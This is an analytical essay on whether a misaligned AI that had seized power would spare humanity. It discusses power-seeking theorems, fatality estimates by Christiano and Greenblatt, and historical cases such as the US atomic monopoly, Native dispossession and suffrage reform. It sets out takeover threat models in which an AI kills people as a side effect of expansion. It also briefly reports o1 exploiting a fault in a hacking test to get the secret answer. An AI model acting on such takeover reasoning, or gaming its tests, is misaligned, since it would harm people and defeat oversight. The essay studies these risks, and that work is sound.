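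Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "cheap lunch" for a plan that returns all the resources it borrows and yields something extra, such as building solar panels that produce more energy than it took to make them. Their first theorem shows that if a cheap lunch in the human region is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, the agent loses nothing by taking it. Their second shows that every best plan takes resources from the human region if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

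The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the human region. Suppose the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth 5 points to the agent. If using the region's resources elsewhere would gain it more than 5 points, every optimal plan still takes some of them.

The theorems show only that the agent takes something. A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how far it might go. Each region is a row of bits that can be 1, 0 or X (disordered). The agent wants as many 1s as possible and gives each region a weight. It can burn a 1 or a 0 to gain one unit of energy, permanently turning that bit into an X, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the human region has a weight of zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, the agent burns every bit in the human region, or all but one.

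Giving the human region a small positive weight doesn't help people much. If that region has a weight of 0.001 and another has a weight of 1, the agent loses only 0.001 by using up a 1 where people live, and gains 1 by using it to turn a 0 into a 1 in the other region. If the human region has a large weight, the agent fills it with 1s, although the people there may want some 0s for their own reasons.

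As in the bargaining model of war, an indifferent AI would leave us alone only if stripping Earth used up more than it yielded. The far larger supply of energy elsewhere wouldn't protect us, because the AI could take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much chemical energy in living matter. People already get a surplus out of the biosphere with much cruder tools than a superintelligence would have.

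### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but not new. As an example of indifference, he says he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But he disputes extending the result to AI systems in general. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that AIs will disempower humanity has to show that they would lack such scruples. In the Bit Universe, the designers presumably choose the weights and would naturally give the human region a large one, so the agent would move resources into it.

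In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines picking a superintelligence's desires at random and asks what it would be rational for it to do. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, another towards keeping its present desires, and a third towards having more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources. If an AI wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to repurpose your atoms first, because that would delay the milk.

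Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer unless we know something about its goals. He thinks the claim predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can do at least as well, by its own standards, as it could from any weaker position.

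These criticisms matter a great deal for whether an AI would try to take over, but less once it has succeeded, because by then its designers have failed to give it the goals they wanted. Thorstad's point about scruples still applies, though. An AI could have the wrong goals overall and still care somewhat about people, and we can't learn whether it would from a theorem about indifferent agents.

### Seventy-seven dollars

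An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson shell). Seen from the Sun, Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would lose that fraction of the energy. In the MIRI essay with the hot-dog example, Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to give it to you.

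Yudkowsky uses the comparison to answer the argument that superintelligences will leave us alone, even if they don't care about us, because the solar system is so big that they will have no use for Earth's resources. The comparison does refute this. A shell with a hole in it collects slightly less energy than a shell without one, so the AI needs a reason to leave the hole. Random generosity wouldn't be enough either. Arnault's whole fortune would cover about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are many more things than that he could spend $77 on.

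The Arnault comparison doesn't rule out that an AI might care about us slightly. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted. Yudkowsky also believes that nobody knows how to make an AI care, but he treats that as a separate, longer argument. He adds that if an AI did care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for it to provide for us, since 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the size still seems relevant because, although it can't make an AI care, a larger solar system means the AI would need to care less to leave us enough.

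The comparison also assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight. An easygoing AI might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky replies that a company would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks that an AI with a hundred unrelated desires would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy. Even a lazy AI, he argues, might build a hard-working one to save itself trouble.

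His evidence that training produces relentless systems was the behavior of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, in a hacking test. The software that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start, so o1 used another fault in the test to restart it and make it print the secret answer. One hacking test can't show what an AI would do after taking over the world, but this one makes it harder to assume that capable systems will be easygoing by default.

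### A billionth or less

Paul Christiano made the opposing case in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of this gain comes from speed, since keeping Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. If it instead expanded its industry as fast as possible, it would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people as a by-product. He thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against human resistance with much less than a trillionth of its resources and still have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from us.

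For humanity today, a trillionth of its resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When the amounts are this small, even a very weak preference for or against human survival matters more than the resources.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month's delay would put about one sixty-billionth of the reachable universe beyond the AI's reach, based on Toby Ord's estimate of the loss from a year's delay.

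An AI could also keep people alive without preserving Earth as it is. It could let the oceans boil and move the survivors into shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, which is called uploading. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, while keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. So an AI with a very weak interest in our survival might well choose shelters or uploads.

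Most of the AI's loss would be distant galaxies that became unreachable during the delay, not resources given to people. People would get one planet at most, although a "share" of one billionth sounds like a lot of galaxies.

### Does slight caring buy a slight share?

Christiano and Greenblatt both expect an AI that cares slightly about people to give up a small share of its resources for them, but this doesn't follow automatically. A shopper who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless she also likes variety. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but would rather have one more galaxy of something else than keep the humans.

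Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and that it would lose one galaxy by sparing humanity. Suppose also that it values our survival as much as 10 million stars, which seems like a lot for a single planet. If its preferences are scope-sensitive, every star is worth the same to it. Sparing us would mean giving up 100 billion stars for something worth 10 million, so it would take the galaxy and let us die.

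Now suppose that the AI's preferences are satiable, and that its satisfaction is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the number of galaxies it has. Suppose also that our survival adds 0.0001 to its satisfaction, which is about what an AI with nothing else would get from 10 million stars, or a ten-thousandth of a galaxy. Once it has a billion galaxies, losing one reduces its satisfaction by only about a billionth of a billionth. It would therefore give up a galaxy to spare us, even if it cared about our survival almost 100 trillion times less.

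Greenblatt replies that he means an agent that would give a certain fraction of its resources to keep people alive, however rich it turned out to be, and that the scope-sensitive AI in this example doesn't care in this way. If an AI with a billion galaxies would give up a millionth of them for us, that would be 1,000 galaxies, and it needs to give up only one. He thinks many people care in this way. Even someone who mostly wants to maximise total happiness probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill a planet of aliens for their resources. But he accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the creatures already using it.

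Whether a misaligned AI would spare humans seems to depend mainly on what kind of motive it has. An AI with something like respect for existing creatures could spare humans even if it would never have created them. An AI that just ranks possible universes would spare them only if it valued humans extraordinarily highly or ran out of good uses for extra galaxies. Nobody knows which kind of motive training would produce in a system capable of taking over the world.

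Greenblatt also notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. An AI might likewise sincerely prefer that humans survive but never get round to arranging it, although he considers this unlikely.

### Where would the caring come from?

Christiano reasons from humans, the one intelligent species we can observe. He thinks humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, even though nothing forces them to. If an AI's motives are as messy as ours, there are many ways a little kindness could end up among them. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. One species isn't much evidence, but Christiano thinks it is better than guesses about how rare kindness is among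 all possible minds.

Soares doubts that humans are kind in the sense this argument needs. He suspects that if we met an immature alien species, we would teach it about friendship instead of leaving it alone or giving it what it wanted. He also argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes much more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

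Christiano concedes that there is some merit to the argument that continued training could remove kindness from AI systems. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not very clever, and it has had little time to change us since. Developers, however, keep training AI systems as they become more capable, so if kindness is a significant handicap in that training, it will eventually disappear.

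It would help to know how current AI systems treat someone who has no power over them. Economists study this in people with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Several recent experiments put language models in the dictator's role. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) takes its task descriptions from experiments on people and varies the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before its task. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), each model has 100 points and chooses how many to give a partner who has none. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses sums from $5 to $15 and compares models' giving in a sad state and a neutral one. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses $100 and tells some models that they are generous or egoistic. In one version, the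 other player receives only 25 cents for every dollar the model gives up.

These games are much too coarse to detect the slight caring that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind. A model that splits $100 in whole dollars can give either nothing or at least 1%, which is ten million times a billionth. With $15, the smallest possible gift is almost 7%. A model that kept everything in such a game might still give up a billionth of its resources to save a species. A closer test would let the model help the recipient enormously by giving up almost nothing. In the 25-cent version, the giver instead loses four times what the recipient gains.

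A generous division would be weak evidence too. A language model has no use for the dollars, and its developers have trained it to give answers that people like. When a model shares after being told that it is generous, it may only be following instructions. And although the other player is powerless, the model is still under its developers' control. An AI that had taken over would be free of that control, and it would be dividing something it wanted.

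### Keeping something like a human

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces us with an improved version. He suggests that people preserving the environment might make deep changes to it, such as ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the landscape to their own taste. An AI that preserved humanity in a similar way might keep a copy with the inconvenient parts removed. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines crude simulated humans who constantly tell the AI that it's doing amazing work.

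If an AI with plenty of resources sets aside a billionth of them for "humans", it will presumably use that share for whatever best suits its interest, and the people who happen to be alive are unlikely to be the best choice. It would have enough to keep us as well, but would do so only if it cared about us in particular.

Even an AI that wanted to give existing people what they wanted would have to decide what that was. It might grant their spoken wishes, but Soares suggests that perhaps only the most careful wishers would then come out alive and well. It might instead work out what they would want after long reflection, but it would be choosing among many ways to do that. A baby's preferences are an even harder case, since it isn't clear whether the AI should let the baby grow up.

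Greenblatt addresses part of this problem through his definition of death. He counts it as death if an AI uploads people who would object on reflection, or rewires their brains so that they approve of it. His survival estimates therefore exclude these outcomes but include people who willingly become uploads.

### Rivals in a hurry

The loss from sparing humanity is tiny only if nobody else takes advantage of the delay. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because a few days' delay may matter enormously to an AI fighting an equal.

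Suppose two equally strong AIs are both doubling in size every month, and one of them pauses for a month to keep Earth livable. It is now half the size of its rival. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the one that paused gets a third instead of half. It loses a sixth of the universe, which is more than 150 million times a billionth. Weak kindness that would easily have protected us from either AI alone would not protect us here. If several AIs were competing, those that dropped such scruples would grow fastest.

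The two AIs could agree to pause together so that neither falls behind. Superintelligences might be very good at making and checking such agreements, but they might also agree to divide Earth's resources between themselves and leave us out. Soares doesn't expect long struggles of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he's right, people have less to fear from competition between AIs, since an AI with no rivals could wait a month without falling behind.

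Impatience has much the same effect as having a rival. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month, an AI that waits a month loses 1% of the value of everything that follows. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also care less about taking over and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt combines these considerations into a rough estimate, in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having seized effectively all power.

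He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because some outside power would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance that this motive isn't enough at about 20%, because of impatience, competition or neglect. That leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which cuts the 20% to 15% and raises the 68% to about 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises it slightly more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

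The AI might also want people dead as an end in itself, perhaps because training left it with some strange preference about humans. Greenblatt thinks this adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Finally, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of everyone alive.

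The result depends heavily on his first number, the 85% chance that an AI would have even a small motive. The reader who imagined the flattering simulations put that chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68% to 12%.

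An AI's slight concern for people also gives them very little protection during the takeover. If killing a billion people would raise the AI's chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up 1% of everything it hopes to win, not a billionth. Christiano expects this to be a problem mainly with weaker AIs, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way to stop people from interfering other than killing them. But mass killing could provoke more resistance, and an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to avoid it.

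John Clark Levin thinks that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would, and that a death toll near half of humanity is unlikely. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can keep deaths low for a while, but deaths can rise suddenly once those systems fail. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

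Levin's forecast isn't conditional on a takeover. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it either kills everyone or keeps a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions. Given a takeover, he puts the expected death toll at about 89%. (That is what you get if every case with more than 1% killed is a takeover and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average.)

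Levin's argument is most convincing for an AI that people can still hurt. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to disarm everyone before they noticed the danger, avoiding a desperate war that would drive up the death toll. Levin thinks this would take an oddly balanced AI that cared enough about people to disarm them gently but not enough to mind killing billions as a side effect. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. When current systems defy people, he says, they often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, and a superintelligence doing the same might kill everyone even at great loss to itself.

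### Alive, but not in charge

Survivors would still have lost control of the future. Greenblatt expects this even if nobody dies, and thinks it would probably make the long-run future much worse. Christiano thinks a takeover would be irreversible and probably a mistake even without billions of deaths. He says he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, not only about whether we die.

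In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares allows that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hasn't thought hard about what would happen to the survivors because he cares so much more about the wider future. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that it is misleading to call death nearly certain if it isn't, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He also suspects that people who say they care mainly about their own families would change their minds if they thought longer.

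Human survival is plausible because an AI with scope-sensitive preferences might give up a billionth of its resources to keep everyone alive, but sharing control could require far more. To let humans decide what happens to half the universe, the AI would have to give up half its resources, so it would need to value human control 500 million times as much as it would need to value our survival to spare us. It might refuse humans even a say over Earth alone if they might use that power to build another AI.

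## What have dominant states and ruling elites done when they had the choice?

Many states and ruling classes have had the power to deny weaker people a say, a position no AI has yet held over humanity. The United States after 1945 came closest to the position of a dominant AI that fears a successor. It alone had the atomic bomb, its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build one too, and some Americans wanted to act before that happened.

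### A very small arsenal

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons began in July 1945 and ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 2 American weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, rising from 6 to 235. Hardly anyone knew the total at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

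Delivering atomic bombs was a bigger problem. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a comparison of the two militaries in these years, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry the weapon before mid-1948, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and about half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,000 feet, too far for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima.

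The Soviet army had about 175 divisions. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in six months, or two by some estimates. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The study predicted that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight.

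So the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage. In the bargaining model of war, its probability of a quick victory was well below 1, and fighting would have been very destructive. Still, the bomb seemed to make Stalin careful. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped his demands on Turkey, and accepted defeat when Western aircraft got around his blockade of Berlin.

### The calls for preventive war

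John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, wanted to attack the Soviet Union at once. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a piece on William Poundstone's book about him, dates his best-known remark to 1950: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Blair (1957), in *Passing of a Great Mind*, credits him with helping to put the West far ahead in the nuclear arms race.

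The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1948), in *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, wrote that the countries in favour of international control of atomic energy should form an alliance and threaten Russia with war unless it accepted inspection. Time attributes a blunter view to him from that November, that the West had to either fight Russia before it got the bomb or submit to it. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to make a conditional threat in order to prevent war. Perkins (1994) calls this conditional advocacy of preventive war. The Spectator (1996) reports that Russell told the BBC in 1959 that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated a preventive war.

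Some senior officers agreed with von Neumann. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini concluded that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with the paragraphs on this point bracketed for his attention. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews later gave a speech along similar lines. Shortly afterward, in 1950, General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force's chief of staff removed him from his post.

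The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have realised, though two reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion found him a bit too enthusiastic about the idea. The timing counts slightly against him, because von Neumann's remark, Anderson's interview and Matthews's speech all date from 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and the best opportunity had passed.

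### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States also offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere and inspect every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working.

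The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Each side was asking the other to give up its means of defence in return for a promise, which is a commitment problem. Stalin also had reason to think the United States and its friends would outvote him in any such authority. The plan would have shared control of the bomb, but it would also have stopped America's only serious rival from building one.

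In the book described by the Rising Powers Initiative, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that cooperation over the atomic bomb had little chance, because Stalin was determined to have his own whatever happened. Truman was willing to consider cooperation at first, but found that pursuing it would ruin him politically, especially after the public learned of Soviet atomic spies.

### Why no attack came

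The small American arsenal and the large Soviet army are enough to explain why Truman didn't attack, but *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives the most weight to a strong moral aversion among Americans to starting wars. It also mentions that the diplomat George Kennan judged Stalin to be much less adventurous than Hitler, which made waiting look safer. Americans also thought they had more time. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

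Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns that Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to the late 1940s, when the military's plans were for winning a war. But Truman had the bracketed paragraphs in front of him and did not adopt them.

It's hard to say how much conscience contributed, because the moral choice was also the prudent one. To separate the two motives, we would need a case in which a state could have disarmed its rival with almost no risk or loss to itself and chose not to.

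In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm every other at the touch of a button, without hurting anyone. He thinks a first strike would then be much more tempting. If the country went on to set up a fair world government, he adds, it isn't clear that anyone would have a good moral objection.

He uses the American monopoly to ask why people with a large lead might not use it to form a singleton. One reason is that people usually value extra resources less as they get more. A state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much, even though the average outcome would be the same amount of territory. People also follow moral rules, settle for what is good enough, act according to the role they think they have, and get confused. And they can't fully trust their own side. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then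 35 of the 60 might exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 might exclude the remaining 15.

An AI might have none of these reasons to hold back. If its preferences were scope-sensitive, it would gamble all its territory for ten times as much at any odds better than 10%. It might be less confused than a human government, and if it worked through copies of itself that shared its goals, it would have less reason to fear a conspiracy.

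Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence with a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than a human in the same position. That seems right, but it leaves open how the singleton would treat people. A button that gave its holder control painlessly would remove one reason to hold back, but also the need to kill anyone in taking control. Moral rules also differ from his other reasons for holding back, since an AI would have them if its developers managed to give it some.

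### Binding yourself while you are ahead

The United States showed more generosity in how it treated its allies than in not attacking the Soviet Union. After 1945 it helped rebuild Western Europe and Japan, and it joined alliances and economic institutions in which weaker countries had a say.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry compares the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and uses self-interest to explain why a winner might restrain itself. The winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build institutions that limit every state, including itself. He argues that it may choose institutions because its lead won't last. Weaker states accept an order that favors the winner because they no longer have to fear that it will bully or abandon them, and the order can survive the winner's decline. He thinks democracies find this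 easier because outsiders can watch and influence how they make decisions.

The argument depends on how long the leading state's dominance lasts, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the state can extract 10 units a year while it dominates and 2 a year afterwards, or get 7 a year throughout if it commits to restraint. Over 30 years, restraint brings in 210 units. Domination brings in 140 if it lasts 10 years and 300 if it lasts all 30.

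An actor with a permanent lead would therefore lack Ikenberry's main reason for restraint. It might still need less enforcement if people accepted its rule willingly, but that would matter little if enforcement took almost no effort.

A rival explanation is that the United States needed strong allies in Europe against the Soviet Union, and might have been less generous without an enemy there. Ikenberry replies, correctly, that American officials were planning the economic institutions before the Cold War began. But Congress approved the large sums for European recovery in 1948, when fear of the Soviet Union was high. Both explanations suggest that the United States was generous to countries it needed.

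### Land worth more than trade

Settlers in North America wanted Native land and, over time, had less and less need of Native people. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European traders depended on Native hunters for furs, and the colonial powers competed for military alliances with Native nations. After the War of 1812, the nations east of the Mississippi could no longer count on British help, and American farmers wanted Native land much more than anything Native people had to sell.

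*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) measured how much land Indigenous nations lost in what is now the contiguous United States. It compared each tribe's earliest documented territory with its recognised land today, using treaties, court records, government archives and the nations' own publications. The area with at least one tribe present fell from about 7 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. The loss was 98.9% when shared land was counted once for every tribe that used it.

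Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1% have no recognised land. Those that still have recognised land hold 2.6% of their former area on average, and half of them hold 0.4% or less. Their present lands are an average of 239 km from their historical ones. The present lands also get less rain and more days of extreme heat, and are less likely to lie over oil and gas. However, they are lower and flatter, which might make them better for farming.

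Farrell and colleagues recorded historical territory by county, so a tribe that used one corner of a county gets credit for all of it. This raises the estimated historical total, but tribes missing from the records lower it, and the researchers think the total is probably too low. Neither problem seems large enough to change the overall result.

Epidemics are part of the explanation, because they killed a great many Native people and left the survivors less able to resist, but they did not themselves transfer ownership of land. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) explains the change from buying land to seizing it much as the bargaining model would. Settlers who had to do their own fighting usually preferred to negotiate. Once a standing army did the fighting and other taxpayers paid for it, seizing land became more attractive.

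Many Americans objected on moral grounds to forcing the Cherokee off their land, but their objections didn't prevent it. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House of Representatives by only 102 to 97. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The government removed the Cherokee anyway in 1838, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

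The United States left these nations something when it could have taken everything, and even 0.4% is vastly more than a billionth. That gives optimists some support, but it was mostly land that settlers didn't want at the time, and the Sioux lost part of theirs once it became valuable. In 1868 the United States promised them a large reservation that included the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota. An army expedition confirmed in 1874 that the hills contained gold, and Congress took them in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

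### Votes to prevent a revolution

Extending the vote, unlike taking land, requires the strong to give up some control. During the nineteenth century, the small groups of wealthy men who governed much of Western Europe gave the vote to people who could use it to raise taxes on the wealthy. In Britain, the number of voters rose from roughly half a million to 800,000 after the Reform Act of 1832, and acts in 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to most men.

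Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that Western elites extended the vote in response to the threat of revolution. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can occasionally organise a revolt. The poor may revolt even if the elite offers them money, because they know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote solves this commitment problem by letting them set taxes themselves in later years. The model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back.

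Suppose a revolution would give the poor 20 units every year. The elite can pay them up to 40 in a year when they threaten to revolt, and pays nothing in other years. At a discount factor of 0.9, the revolution is worth 200 units to the poor, while accepting payments is worth up to 40 + 360*q*, where *q* is the chance of a threat in each later year. When threats are common, with *q* at 0.6, payments are worth up to 256, so the elite can keep the peace without sharing power. But if *q* is only 0.1, payments are worth at most 76, and the elite has to offer the vote to prevent a revolution. The vote will satisfy the poor if it brings them more than 20 units a year.

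The poor therefore get the vote when their power to revolt is temporary. If it is permanent, they can rely on the elite to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had a powerful and permanent socialist movement, created a welfare state while its old elite kept control of the government. If the poor can never revolt, they get neither money nor votes. People living under an actor with a decisive strategic advantage would be in this position.

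There is good evidence that some reformers thought this way. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 act, told Parliament he wanted reform to make revolution unnecessary.

### Reform without a threat

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that members of an elite may want to extend the vote even if nobody threatens them, because a larger electorate changes how politicians compete. A politician can win a small electorate by giving favours, such as government jobs, to just over half of the voters. As the number of voters grows, each favour becomes too small to win anyone over, and politicians do better by offering things that benefit everybody, like clean water.

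Suppose a government has 100 units to spend and 100 people can vote. A public water supply would use the whole budget and be worth 1.5 units to each voter. A politician who promises it will lose to one who promises favours worth nearly 2 units each to 51 voters. Voters then get an average of 1 unit each, which is less than the water supply would give them. If 1,000 people can vote, the same budget would give a bare majority only about 0.2 units each in favours, so the water supply wins. The original 100 voters are better off on average because they shared the vote.

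British towns did spend much more on sanitation and other public services as the century went on, and patronage declined. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) reaches a related result with fewer assumptions. In its model, ruling elites adopt elections as a better way of sharing power among themselves, even though they face no rebellion, redistribute nothing and cannot make binding commitments.

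These are the best examples here of people giving up some control without being forced to. But the elites in both models are many competing people who extend the vote or hold elections to manage that competition. A single ruler or AI could build the water supply without asking anyone.

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) checked both explanations against every case of democratisation he could identify since 1800. Popular unrest came before 75 to 84% of them, which seems to support Acemoglu and Robinson, but only 4 to 6% fit their whole account, in which the government gives political rights to the poor, money then flows from rich to poor, and the protesters go home. Lizzeri and Persico's account fits 1 to 2% of cases.

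The test is strict, and somewhat unfair to Lizzeri and Persico, who were explaining only who gets to vote, not every kind of democratic reform. Britain also shows how hard it is to assign a case to one theory. Treisman thinks its early reforms may fit Lizzeri and Persico's theory. The 1884 act probably fits Acemoglu and Robinson's, because rural demonstrations had alarmed some members of Parliament, but it also fits a third theory, in which a party extends the vote to win elections. One of the ministers behind the act expected it to give the Liberals a majority.

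### Power lost by accident

Treisman argues that most rulers who lost power to democracy were trying to stay in power. He began with 316 episodes that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation, and dropped 46 in which he could find no real democratic reform. He summarised each of the remaining 270 using histories, newspapers, memoirs and diaries. He then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that each theory fitted the episode and that a mistake by the ruler had helped bring democracy about.

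He counts a ruler's choice as a mistake if another feasible action would have served the ruler better, given the true probabilities. A ruler can therefore make a mistake while reasoning perfectly from bad information, but giving up power because he wants to avoid bloodshed doesn't count as one.

| How democracy came about | Average share of cases | Range across the eight definitions |
|---|---|---|
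| The ruler chose it and made no clear mistake | 23% | 14–31% |
| The ruler fell without making a clear mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| At least one mistake by the ruler or his allies contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

Rulers made many kinds of mistakes. Louis-Philippe of France refused to add even 50,000 voters to the electorate in 1848, and lost his throne. General Pinochet of Chile was so sure of his popularity that he held a referendum on his rule in 1988, and was furious when he lost. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands because he thought Britain wouldn't fight. Mikhail Gorbachev introduced reforms to strengthen Soviet socialism and couldn't control what followed. The middle row of the table is nearly empty, but Treisman gives an example from Ecuador in Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*. Protests there during the Depression forced out a president who seems to have had no way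 to save himself.

Even the 23% includes cases that had causes other than a ruler's generosity. In about two thirds of them, none of the five main theories of deliberate reform fits, and the reasons included foreign occupation and international pressure. Some rulers did reform willingly, such as Frederick VII of Denmark, who accepted a constitutional monarchy in 1848.

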